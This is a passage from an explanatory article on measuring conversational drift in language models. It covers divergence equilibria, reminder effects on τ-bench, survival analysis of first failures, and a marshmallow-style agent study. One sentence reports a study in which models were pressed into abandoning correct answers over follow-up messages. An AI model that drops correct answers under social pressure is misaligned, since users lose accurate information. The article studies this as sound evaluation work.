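where q_t(y) is the tested model's probability for a continuation y, p_t(y) is GPT-4.1's, and the sum runs over all continuations. Suppose there are only two, one formal and one chatty. If the tested model gives each a probability of 0.5 and GPT-4.1 gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical.

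In one experiment, models had to rewrite a passage for eight turns as three formal bullet points of limited length. Later requests, such as one for a personal anecdote, made these rules harder to follow. The other experiment used τ-bench, a benchmark in which a simulated customer tries to achieve a goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, by talking to an agent that can use a shop's or airline's tools. The tested models played the customer.

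The proposed account of the time course is

D_{t+1} = D_t + g(D_t) + η_t − δ_t,

where g is the systematic tendency to drift or recover, η_t is random variation and δ_t is the effect of a reminder. To estimate the tendency, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line to the changes between turns, change = a + bD_t. The line predicts no change at D* = −a/b, which they call the equilibrium. Without noise, each turn multiplies the distance from D* by 1 + b so, as with the attractors in the telephone game, the values converge if 1 + b lies between −1 and 1.

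For Llama 3.1 8B without reminders, the fitted values were a = 29.202 and b = −1.432, so D* is about 20.4 and 1 + b is −0.432. Starting from an invented value of 10, the equation gives:

| Turn | Divergence | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | −10.4 |
| 2 | 24.9 | +4.5 |
| 3 | 18.5 | −1.9 |
| 4 | 21.2 | +0.8 |
| 5 | 20.0 | −0.4 |
| 6 | 20.5 | +0.2 |

The divergence swings above and below a level greater than zero and soon settles there. A stable equilibrium can therefore be far from the reference.

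On τ-bench, divergence stayed within a fairly narrow band without intervention. The researchers then restated the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7. The next table gives averages over all turns. An LLM judge, OpenAI's o1, scored alignment from 1 to 5.

| Model | Divergence without reminders | With reminders | Judge's score without reminders | With reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 | 5.39 (−7.5%) | 2.84 | 3.30 |
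| Qwen 2 7B | 6.82 | 6.38 (−6.5%) | 2.86 | 3.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 | 6.07 (−11.8%) | 2.69 | 3.42 |

The averages include the turns before the first reminder, so they may understate the reminder's immediate effect. In some cases divergence rose again later, much as the simulated students' symptoms faded between persona reminders. The paper also mentions reductions of up to 30 per cent, but these come from figures on another scale that don't match the averages.

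### How far the equilibrium can be trusted

Noise alone can produce a negative slope b, even if no force pulls the model back. If divergence varied at random around a constant, an unusually high value would tend to be followed by a more ordinary one, and the slope would be about −1. The fitted slopes for Llama 3.1 70B were −1.05 without reminders and −1.01 with them. These values are consistent with a steady average, but they aren't evidence of a force pulling the model back.

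The fits also seem to rest on very few points. The rank correlations that Dongre and colleagues report are all values that seven pairs of numbers can produce, and a single eight-turn series has seven steps. In a series that short, even a quantity that wanders freely often gives a negative slope.

The fitted equilibria are also weak evidence that reminders help. With reminders, the equilibrium rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama 3.1 70B and fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for the 8B model. The paper presents the fall as an improvement, but the 8B model's slope with reminders was −2.444, so 1 + b is −1.444 and every turn moves the divergence further from the supposed equilibrium. From the same starting value of 10, the equation gives 28.5, 1.8, 40.3 and −15.3, although a divergence can't be negative. The τ-bench averages are better evidence.

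Using GPT-4.1 as the reference causes a more basic problem for measuring narrative drift, because the history it receives includes any earlier mistakes. In the invented village fair, if both models kept planning with the mistaken budget of 800, their divergence could be close to zero even though their shared account was false. GPT-4.1 is also not a perfectly steady reference, since its fitted divergence from itself was 1.8 instead of zero.

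The researchers also kept the τ-bench agent's replies fixed so that they could compare models. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether a live partner would amplify a customer's odd phrase, as may happen when two copies of Claude talk. Eight turns of rewriting were also too few to test what happens after 73 interactions, let alone 300.

*AMEL* (2026) provides some evidence that drift levels off over a longer stretch. Models judged an item after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier turns, 90 per cent of which had ended in the same verdict. The one-sided history biased the next judgment, but 50 turns had no greater effect than 5. However, the experiment set the earlier verdicts in advance, so a model's bias in one judgment couldn't affect the next.

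Finally, a stable average can hide large breaks in individual conversations. Suppose that at each turn a different 5 of 100 conversations go badly wrong and then recover. The average divergence is the same at every turn, but after ten turns half the conversations have gone badly wrong at least once.

### Counting the time to the first break

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment, describes this risk directly. The researcher defines an event, such as the first contradiction of an opening fact, and records the turn at which it occurs. The hazard h(t) is the probability that the event happens at turn t, given that it hasn't happened earlier. The share of conversations that get through turn t without the event is

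S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

Survival analysis treats conversations that end before any break in consistency as censored. They count as at risk until they end, with no assumption that they would have stayed consistent if they had continued. In this invented example, 100 conversations begin and 24 of them end after turn 2 without a break.

| Turn | Conversations at risk | First breaks | Hazard | Survival |
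|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 80 | 16 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 40 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 32 | 4 | 0.125 | 0.45 |

Survival keeps falling over the first three turns although the risk per turn is constant. Of the 100 conversations, 52 had no observed break, but 52% is too high an estimate of survival to turn 4 because it ignores censoring. The Kaplan–Meier estimate accounts for censoring by multiplying together the share of conversations that survive each turn, counting only those still being observed.

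The hazard could be lower at turn 4 even if no conversation became safer. Suppose that 40 of 100 conversations have a 50 per cent risk at every turn and the other 60 have none. The overall hazard is 20 per cent at turn 1, 12.5 per cent at turn 2 and about 7 per cent at turn 3, because the at-risk conversations drop out.

Researchers disagree about a similar question in work on how long a task AI agents can complete. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up an earlier hypothesis that the risk of failure is constant after a new analysis suggested that it falls during a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of easier and harder tasks can produce the same pattern even if the risk within each task is constant or rising. Repeated runs of the same task can help separate these explanations. To study drift, researchers would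 similarly need many runs from each conversation opening.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) have a similar problem in *Time-To-Inconsistency*. They pressed nine models to abandon correct answers over up to eight follow-up messages. Abrupt changes between consecutive user messages raised the risk of a first wrong answer, whereas a large accumulated change seemed to protect against one. But one of their two main methods uses totals for whole conversations, and conversations that go longer without a wrong answer have more time to accumulate change. The paper also reports that the quarter of conversations with the most accumulated change fail soonest, which contradicts the protective effect. Moreover, it uses "drift" to mean change in the user's messages, not in the model's account.

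### Eight models and a marshmallow

The largest of these survival studies, *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026), adapts a psychological test in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait for two. Agents faced the same choice at each of 20 steps. Eating the marshmallow ended the run, and an agent that waited through all 20 steps received two.

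The researchers collected 84,540 runs from eight models, including Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek 3.1. They varied the age and cravings in an agent's persona, whether it could see what other agents did, and whether it had to question itself before deciding. Agents ate early in 14,025 runs, or 16.6 per cent. The paper gives 17.6 per cent, which appears to be an average over experimental conditions.

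Much of the risk came at the first step, when 6.2 per cent of agents ate, according to the paper's averages. Among those that waited, the risk averaged only about 0.7 per cent per step after that. The pattern varied by model. GPT-4o mini's risk stayed low nearly throughout, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's was concentrated in the first two or three steps. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had an early peak and another rise from step 14. A single curve for all eight models would hide that late rise, the pattern most relevant to compounding.

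Personas had the largest effects. At any given step, the odds of eating were 8.65 times as high for an agent playing a child as for one playing an adult. If the adult's risk were 1 per cent, the child's would be about 8 per cent. Seeing other agents' choices made no clear difference to the overall risk of eating, but 5 per cent of the agents that ate after seeing them cited their peers as a reason.

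An agent that ate a marshmallow changed its behaviour, but not necessarily its story. The rules allowed eating at any time, and the agent could still describe every earlier event correctly. An agent told to be a child who craves marshmallows might be keeping to its persona by eating one. Bogdanov and colleagues accept that differences between personas may reflect goals suggested by the prompts. Their results show that the timing of a failure can vary greatly between models, but they don't measure the rate of narrative drift.

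### Distance, speed and first failure

Average distance, rate of change and time to first break answer different questions, even about one conversation. In the village fair example, they give these results:

| Question | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How far is the account from its reference? | Opening facts lost by turn 10 | 2 of 5 |
| Is it still moving away? | Further facts lost per turn | None after turn 6 |
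| When did it first fail? | First contradiction | Turn 4 |

The drift levelled off at turn 6, but by then the plan was already wrong. The Claude conversations that ended in single emoji had also nearly stopped changing, but far from where they began. Levelling off is reassuring only if the drift stops close enough to the reference for the agents' purpose.

The average distance across many conversations can stay flat while the share of conversations with no breaks keeps falling. The stable averages that Dongre and colleagues found are therefore compatible with the film-plot results, in which even GPT-5.2 usually failed within 20 turns.

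None of these survival studies can show whether one break makes the next more likely, because they stop at the first break. Sinha and colleagues could test this for arithmetic because their models carried on after a mistake. To test it in a shared story, researchers would have to let the agents continue after the first contradiction, keep comparing their messages with the original facts, and check whether later contradictions come at shorter intervals.
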